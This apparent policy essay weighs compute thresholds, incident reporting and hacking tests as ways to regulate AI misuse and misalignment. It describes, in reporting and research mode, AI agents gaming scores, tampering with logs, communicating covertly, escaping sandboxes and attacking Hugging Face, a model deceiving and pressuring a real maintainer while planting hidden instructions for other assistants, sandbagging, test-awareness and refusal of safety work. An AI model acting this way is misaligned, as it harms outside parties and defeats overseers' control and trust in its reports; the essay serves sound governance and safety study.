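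Tests before release still work for open models, and are arguably more useful there, because the developer can't recall a model once it is released. Tests on closed models are useful too, because if open models catch up within months, a worrying result gives everyone else that long to prepare.

### Reporting, testing and compute thresholds

The misuse evidence alone strongly supports incident reporting, mainly because of the cyber attacks. The NCSC went from expecting a rise to observing one within three weeks, and dated its start to September, so officials were apparently slow to learn of it. Reporting is also cheap. If a reporting duty cost $50 million a year (another invented figure), it would pay for itself by helping to prevent one $1 billion attack every 20 years.

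However, the evidence supports a somewhat different duty from the ones in force. The European deadlines start when a developer learns of its model's involvement, and the developer of an open model may never find out. Victims and the firms that help them recover would often know first. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that a person supervises throughout. ThreatRoundup points out that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks in the campaigns the FBI described, unlike in the incidents that summer in which models under test broke into systems unprompted. A legislator concerned only with misuse would want to hear about the campaigns well before the damage reached $1 billion.

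The misuse evidence supports capability evaluations strongly in cyber security and moderately in biology. Results on AISI's network differed sharply between one generation of models and the next, and Amazon's radiological test led to a repair. Without agreed tests, officials tend to improvise. SecureBio recounts that the Commerce Department, alarmed about Fable 5, reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. The biology evidence justifies paying for tests, particularly more laboratory trials with newer models and more skilled participants, but it doesn't yet justify delaying a model for long just because it scores well on written questions.

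Of all the measures, compute thresholds have the least support from the misuse evidence. None of the trials measured whether a model trained with more computation gives novices more uplift, and the autumn's attackers used cheap models and a free program. The evidence does support using a threshold as a rough way to decide which developers must run tests. But a legislator concerned only with hackers and terrorists could just as well choose developers by their models' test scores, or require tests of any powerful model about to become downloadable. The argument is slightly better for the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that Executive Order 14110 set for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because Peppin and colleagues also recommended concentrating on AI built for biology. However, they had no evidence that the danger begins at that number or any other.

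## Whether compute thresholds reach misalignment

Weak support from the misuse evidence would matter less if compute thresholds greatly reduced misalignment risk. Thresholds seem neutral between misuse and misalignment, because an official can apply one without deciding whether to worry about terrorists or about the model itself. Developers have generally used extra computation to make models better at many things. A model above the threshold should therefore be better than its predecessors at biology and hacking, as well as at planning, working alone and hiding what it is doing.

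A threshold removes no risk by itself, however; it only determines which models or companies have duties. Its coverage is therefore the share of misalignment risk that comes from the models it selects, multiplied by the share of that risk the duties remove. In the earlier example, a redesigned hacking law cut expected misalignment losses by 20% instead of 5%, for an extra $3 billion. If the models above the threshold accounted for only 40% of the risk, those cuts would shrink to 8% and 2%. The redesign would then be worth the extra $3 billion only if the expected loss from misalignment exceeded $50 billion, up from $20 billion.

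### The duties above each line

| Threshold | Law | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Tell the federal government about training, the security of the weights and test results |
| 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Make the same reports |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers |
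| 10^26, plus annual revenue above $500 million | California SB 53 | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |

California requires any developer above the compute threshold to report incidents, whatever its size, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, only large developers have to send the state their assessments of internal use. This difference matters for misalignment because a misaligned model might first cause harm during internal use.

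The European threshold is ten times lower and also less rigid. The Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. California's officials have no such power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI rules are more alike in their methods than in their scope.

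### How a fixed number ages

No one derived the threshold of 10^26 operations from evidence about danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) finds nothing in the research literature to suggest that models above it are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. When California legislators used the same number in SB 1047, most supporters defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

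Since then, developers have learned to get more from each operation. MIRI told Romney's office in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. About 38 months passed between October 2023, when Biden signed the order, and December 2026. That is 4.75 halvings, which divide the original requirement by about 27:

10^26 ÷ 2^(38/8) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24.

MIRI took its rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, who gave a range of roughly five to 14 months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year, which is considerably faster. At that rate the requirement falls by a factor of about 290:

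10^26 ÷ 6^(38/12) ≈ 3.4 × 10^23.

| Date | Compute needed if it halves every eight months | Compute needed at a sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| October 2024 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| December 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^23 |

On either estimate, a developer could now match the performance that 10^26 operations would have produced in October 2023 and stay below even the European threshold. Both estimates are averages over many tasks and training methods, and the compute needed for the skills that matter in hacking or deception may have fallen at a different rate. But even at the slowest rate in the 2024 range, a halving every 14 months, the compute needed to match that performance would have fallen to about 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

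MIRI's remedy was to lower the threshold over time and let a regulator change it quickly. Lowering it gets expensive for small developers. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, 3.7 × 10^24 cost about $5 million, and 3.4 × 10^23 cost less than $500,000. A threshold of 3.4 × 10^23 operations would impose duties on start-ups and perhaps some university laboratories.

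Others want the threshold to rise. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, suggests testing one generation of large models and, if they prove harmless, raising the threshold to the next. The disagreement is partly about what the threshold is for. A rising threshold works for spotting a dangerous ability when it first appears. But once one model has that ability, models trained with less compute will soon have it too, and only a falling threshold would cover them.

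### Claude models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

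This is much better evidence than the calculation above, because it comes from a company that knows how much compute it used. Anthropic could still be covered by California's SB 53, under which a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it trains one model above 10^26 operations. Kaplan said "most", not all, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, guesses that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded that threshold and that the next one will far exceed it.

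But several of the duties, including the duty to publish a report with each new model, apply only to models that are themselves above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore release one of the most capable models in the world without California law requiring a report on it. It might publish one anyway, but the law would not be the reason. The European duties would still apply to any of these models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, though the phrase "considerably less" is too vague to show how many did.

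California's legislators anticipated part of the problem. SB 53, as published on AGORA, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risk and require more legislation. It doesn't mention frontier models that a large company trained with little compute. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, according to the California Legislature. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the final law, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

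Changing the threshold wouldn't settle which compute counts towards it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data or the compute it lost when a run failed. If a run of 8 × 10^25 operations fails halfway and starts again, the developer has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The finished model is above the threshold only if the law counts the failed attempt, so a developer that wants to avoid the duties has an incentive to exclude it.

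### Whether the two risks need different triggers

A person planning an attack may need a model to be good at only one thing, which is why Executive Order 14110 set a lower compute threshold for biological models. Small general models can also be strong in a dangerous subject. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024 alongside the larger o1, beat many frontier models at mathematics and at coding, which is useful for cyberattacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

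For misalignment, a narrow skill probably matters less than what the model is free to do with it. A model that answers one question at a time has few chances to pursue an aim of its own. The same model, with the same training compute, has many more if it works for days without supervision and can change the company's code.

Run-time computation matters too. The o1 models do better on many tasks when given more time to reason, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that reasoning models like these drove a recent acceleration on three of four measures of capability. A company can also run many copies of a model together. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

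Adding run-time computation to the training total, as some people suggest, would barely help. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter to generate one token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11. If a developer runs 1,000 copies for a year and each writes 100 tokens a second, they use about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 0.6% of the 10^26 threshold. Even if they read ten times as much as they write, the total is only about 7%. A thousand agents working inside a company for a year could do a great deal of harm, but their computation would almost never bring a model over the threshold.

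A developer's internal use of its models creates risks that no measurement of a single model would show. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone but dangerous when connected to the other. They also imagine a misaligned model that helps build its successors or monitor the company's security. The successors might fall below any threshold and still inherit the misalignment.

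Regulators can learn something about misalignment from training compute. A model that is bad at everything will also be bad at deceiving its developer, and the most capable models still tend to come from companies with a lot of chips. But Ball and Ramakrishnan suspect that the tendency to deceive may depend more on particular training methods, such as some kinds of reinforcement learning, than on the amount of compute. If so, two models trained with the same amount of compute could pose very different risks.

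### Thresholds as a first filter

Transformer defends compute thresholds but concedes that compute is a crude measure of risk. It proposes using compute only to decide which models to test, and basing any restrictions on the results. The tests would check whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it poses more speculative dangers, such as being able to copy itself. Without a compute threshold, governments would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would ruin many start-ups, and most of the models tested would be ones that nobody had reason to fear.

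The filter also works before training starts, whereas a regulator can't count a model's users or measure its effect on the world until after release. This matters more for misalignment than for misuse, because a misaligned model can do harm before release. A trigger based on dangerous behavior would take effect later, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would give developers a reason not to look for that behavior.

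When Transformer published its defence, the models trained with the most compute had consistently been the most capable language models, and Transformer expected new dangers to appear first in models trained with even more. Kaplan's figures undermine that assumption for the 10^26 threshold. Transformer anticipated something like this. Because OpenAI had just released the first o1 models, it suggested that a law could also cover models trained with less compute if they were as capable as those above the threshold. It called this "a bit of a fudge". The provision would be useful, but someone would have to measure the smaller models' capabilities, which brings back some of the testing that the threshold was supposed to avoid.

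Another possible filter is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company set limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone. That milestone concerns misalignment, so the proposal addresses the problem more directly than most. A loss limit would also stay useful longer than a compute limit, because loss falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to do the first stage of training. But Kaplan, replying to Pachocki, notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss many of the skills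 a model needs to act on its own.

In 2023, 10^26 operations was a reasonable threshold for identifying models that might be misaligned, but it is now too high. California could fix much of this by lowering the threshold while keeping its revenue test for the heavier duties. Anthropic's smaller models would then be covered, while a start-up that spent $5 million on training would only have to publish a report with each model, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

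### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the law to companies. In their sample text, a developer has duties if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to the regulation of banks, whose products change quickly and can suddenly become risky because of something the bank does. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve products one at a time, since a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

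A company above the threshold might have to disclose regularly whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or using. Nobody would need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, or whether training it took 9 × 10^25 operations or 11 × 10^25. The rules could also cover how the company protects its training methods, watches for disloyal employees and supervises its own agents. They would address misalignment much more broadly than a compute threshold for each model, because they would cover internal use and run-time computation without a separate threshold for either.

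How much risk such a rule removes would depend on the duties it imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what those should be, but their examples range from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, which any such rule would surely cover.) Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but banking regulators already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one.

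More recent proposals would measure what a company does with its computers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log all of their chip time and limit the share that goes to making models more capable, which falls from 66% to 20% in their illustration. They warn that companies could cheat on a basic version of the scheme, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Despite the figures for Claude, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so it may still be worth measuring across a whole company after it has stopped being a good way to classify single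 models.

The company approach misses dangerous models from smaller developers, a serious gap for which its proponents admit they don't have a very good answer. A university could release a biological model without spending anything close to $1 billion. The attackers of autumn 2026 often used cheap open models, and some of those could come from developers below the threshold. A legislator who cares only about misuse has good reason to prefer a rule that covers such models, whoever made them. Someone worried mainly about misalignment would probably accept the gap, at least while the most capable agents are inside a few rich companies.

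A law could use both triggers. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several signs of a company's scale, including 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual spending on AI research. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as an open question in carrying out SB 53. Each trigger would still need its own justification, and the evidence on misuse gives little support to the trigger that would do most to address misalignment.

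Some politicians have started to cite misalignment openly as a reason for regulation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that can train a more powerful successor on its own. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends giving the state power to cap such self-improvement and setting baseline standards for all AI companies. Newsom's office defends these powers by citing models that escaped their test environments and the danger of people losing control of AI development.

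## Whether tests built for misuse reveal misalignment

The best-known escapes of 2026 happened during hacking tests, which companies and governments run mainly because they fear misuse. These tests have therefore revealed some misalignment, but only by accident, so lawmakers can't rely on mandatory hacking tests to reveal more.

### What each test asks

In a misuse test, the tester plays the attacker and sees what a person can get out of a model. In a misalignment test, or propensity evaluation, the tester gives the model an ordinary job with a chance to cheat and sees whether it does.

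Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but two Claude models often refused to engage with the safety work. Testing whether the models would help someone build a weapon would have revealed neither result.

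Misalignment tests are harder to trust than tests of capability. AISI, where Souly and colleagues work, calls predicting whether a model will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what it can do. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whereas good behaviour in a misalignment test may mean that the model usually behaves well or that it recognised the test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned.

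Tests can also miss rare misbehavior. A single success is enough to show that a model can hack, but if an agent misbehaves in one job out of 1,000, a test with 100 jobs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The tester would need roughly 3,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

### What a hacking test can rule out

If skilled testers give a model every advantage and it still can't break into a poorly defended network, it is unlikely to do so on its own, whatever its aims. A low score therefore means less risk of hacking from both misuse and misalignment. A high score, which the strongest models now get, gives no such reassurance, and it doesn't show whether the model would hack without being asked.

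A low score on a misuse test can mislead if the model underperforms on purpose, or if testers examine one agent at a time and the company then runs hundreds that can pool their work. A hacking test also does not measure some skills that matter for misalignment, such as recognising a test or deceiving a supervisor.

Safeguards against misuse carry over to misalignment less well than low test scores do. Many screen for harmful requests, but a misaligned model can use harmful means to carry out a harmless request. In both July incidents described below, the testers had made a legitimate request to solve a hacking exercise.

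A single test can sometimes show both what a model is able to do and what it tends to do. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts how a researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet, which it hadn't been asked to do. The escape demonstrated its ability, and this further step gave some evidence of how it behaves without instructions.

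### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It wanted the agents to work separately and gave them no internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

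According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had started during training, when agents first left an unauthorised message for other agents on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it didn't know about the improvised message board. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had got out again and set up a new board.

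Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' behavior for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass.

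The attack could not have raised the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the correct flag by cheating. But some had read online that the scorer also checked whether an agent had found the flag through the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version didn't include the check. Of the exercises the agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have no known solution.

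The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. From 13 to 19 July they attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster. The outside investigators did not examine most of this second attack because OpenAI had ended their review period on 13 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. California law did not require OpenAI to report that break-in.

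Some agents refused to take part. One looked at the board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. Another stopped because it had no authorisation to attack a real company, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A score for hacking ability does not measure any of the four patterns that OpenAI identifies behind the incident: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals.

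### Claude Mythos 5 and a software maintainer

Later that month AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' filters. It had also left internet access on, partly so that the agents could download tools, so they didn't have to escape to reach the outside world. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

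In the most serious case, Mythos 5's task was to find protected data inside the simulated network. It tried to reach the data through a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created fake people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and left hidden instructions for other programmers' AI assistants. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people rather than on any technical barrier.

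In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue while another AI system simulated the internet. Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

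The investigators also asked the model about its situation. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Mythos 5 could therefore have passed a test that consisted only of questions about what would be wrong, even though the same information didn't change what it did. Five of the six other models compared also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would suffer.

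Mythos 5 had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks. They had no access to the training data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

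To find out whether the incident was a fluke, researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that tempted a model to attack someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
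| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable attack, so a model with the same habits but better hacking skills might score much worse. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, which is more encouraging. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Even if Opus 5.5 never noticed the test, 300 runs without an attack would be consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 1%.

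GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may therefore have treated the attack as harmless, though it was still breaking the rules of the exercise.

### Did the tests find the danger or create it?

Supporters of the misuse-first strategy can cite both incidents. AISI tests hacking ability largely because people might misuse it, and this test produced the clearest real-world case of model deception that AISI had seen. Without the fear of hackers, AISI might not have run such a test, and the same behavior could have first appeared where nobody was looking.

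However, the test scores didn't reveal the misbehavior. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic, and OpenAI's alert picked up odd activity on its internal systems. A scorer that recorded only whether an agent had found the flag would have counted the attack on the maintainer as an ordinary failed attempt. A hacking test can reveal misalignment only if a person or monitoring program also checks how the agent went about the task.

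That check may take fairly little extra work, since companies run the test anyway. OpenAI had programs that monitor agents' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitoring with what it learned from the incident, so this estimate probably makes the monitors look somewhat better than they are.

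The opposite reading is that these tests caused the harm they were meant to help prevent. OpenAI told its models to hack, weakened their safeguards and gave them exercises that no model had solved. AISI mistakenly led some agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Hugging Face could reasonably argue that it would have been safer without the test.

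Anthropic's experience partly supports this reading. It found four incidents in hacking tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

But the hacking tests don't explain all of the misbehavior. OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages during training in May. Another agent, assigned to recreate a software package, exploited a flaw to get the original and copied it. In some of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly. The test conditions probably made an existing tendency much more likely to appear, and much more dangerous when it did.

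A hundredfold reduction is also less comforting for a company that runs many agents. Suppose the rate falls from one in ten to one in 1,000. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If 30,000 agents were all given an impossible exercise, about 30 would still break into something. Ordinary work offers far fewer reasons to hack, so the real number should be much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

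Evaluators now have to choose between safer tests and more realistic ones. AISI is restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, which makes another attack on outsiders less likely. But the more a test relies on a simulated internet, the more likely a model is to notice the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behavior seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. Such a claim can be false, as it was when Mythos 5 said that a real person was part of a simulation.

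### A security failure or an alignment failure

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think the incidents are mainly a problem of poor security. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had used them. They expect more benefit from extra spending on control (limiting and monitoring what agents can do) than on alignment.

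They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is bound to be catastrophic. They would rather identify particular dangers and defend against each one. They consider cyberattacks an urgent case because an agent can carry one out by itself.

Many alignment researchers see a deeper failure. Kapoor and Narayanan describe these researchers as expecting agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make loss-of-control incidents more common and more damaging as the agents become more capable. Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), thinks the investigation's findings match what people worried about alignment had predicted, in more ways than even Mowshowitz had expected. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the three investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

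Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the warning came early. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. This is a fair point, and it supports their view that dangerous abilities will appear gradually enough for people to respond. But this reassurance depends on agents remaining bad at hiding their actions.

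The evidence on monitoring is mixed. OpenAI's monitoring programs did well when it ran them on records of the incident, but in one of Anthropic's incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. Strong isolation doesn't depend on what the model believes, but OpenAI's agents got out of an environment the company had tested. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that controlling agents is not a solved problem. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies hurried to lock agents down after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind.

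A hacking test covers more misalignment risk if Kapoor and Narayanan are right than if the alignment researchers are. On Kapoor and Narayanan's view, a company mainly needs to know how strong its barriers must be, and it can learn a good deal about that from a hacking test. On the alignment researchers' view, barriers will eventually fail against a model that tries to get past them, so the company also needs to know what the model tends to do.

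### Whether misalignment still needs the misuse case

Before 2026, people arguing for propensity evaluations relied mostly on laboratory experiments and odd incidents such as Bing's threats. They can now point out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and that Mythos 5 tried to deceive a maintainer. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot".

The incidents have also changed sceptics' minds, without any need for an argument about terrorists. Kapoor and Narayanan write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures against loss of control, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

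So supporters of a propensity evaluation have less need to rely on the argument from misuse, at least for a test of whether agents break into systems without permission. The July incidents are weaker evidence for testing whether a model resists being shut down. In the earlier example, adding a propensity evaluation to the hacking law made sense only if the expected loss from misalignment was above $20 billion. The incidents make it hard to argue that this loss is zero, but they did little damage. Showing that the expected loss is above $20 billion still requires an argument about what more capable agents might do beyond stealing some data.

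### Combining the two kinds of test

A misuse test could also be one part of a broader assessment. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, borrow an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act on it, and weak control. They use 29 tasks to measure 13 aspects of a model's behavior and group the results into three scores:

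- **Motive** covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy.
- **Capability** covers working autonomously, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **Evasion** covers awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

They multiply the three scores to get an overall one:

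loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion.

Because the factors are multiplied, a very low score on one keeps the total low. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for capability but 0.2 for both motive and evasion, for a total of 0.036. Another scores 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for each of the others, for a total of 0.15. The second model's total is about four times higher, even though a misuse test would rank the first as more dangerous.

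Huang and colleagues checked the score against 400 simulated cases, 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. The scenarios involved models expanding their abilities without permission, undermining rival agents, hiding a second objective, or working with other agents to get around restrictions. A model failed a case if it completed the harmful objective and another model, GPT-4.1, didn't catch the harmful behavior when reviewing the record.

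Across 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across individual model-scenario pairs it was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evasion. A regulator who looked only at capability would have treated the two models much the same. The researchers also reduced failures by retraining models and monitoring them for the weaknesses the tests had found.

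This is promising, but 13 models is a small sample, and five of them are from Alibaba's Qwen family. Even if all 13 were unrelated, a correlation of 0.84 would be consistent with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario by combining one aspect from each of the three groups, so the scenarios resemble the tests that are supposed to predict them. A model that recognises a simulation could do well on both.

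None of the models from the July incidents was among the 13 models. A useful next step would be to use the framework to score Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which differed greatly in AISI's scenarios, and see whether their scores also differ.

### Testing before release and use before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement to test powerful models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. Officials use classified hacking benchmarks to decide which models the arrangement covers. By its terms, the order creates no licensing requirement, although a company that wants federal contracts would find it hard to refuse to take part.

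A month is long enough to learn something about misalignment as well as hacking. Officials could give agents long exercises, some of them impossible, and review what the agents did. But the order is about cyber threats and doesn't require this. A model could also be unreliable in many ways without being good enough at hacking to qualify under it.

The order would probably have missed the main model in the Hugging Face incident, because its 30-day period comes before a model's release and OpenAI didn't plan to release this one. The tests may also come late for models that a company does plan to sell. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training, about six weeks before the company restarted the hacking tests in July. Mythos 5 had been in use since June when AISI discovered its behavior in late July.

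Misalignment can matter most inside the company that develops the model. Pistillo and colleagues point out that developers use their most capable systems internally first, and increasingly to do AI research. AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's monitoring programs flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. A misaligned agent doing this research could pass its misalignment on to the company's next model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan imagined, or interfere with that model's tests. Either could happen before officials receive the new model for their 30 days.

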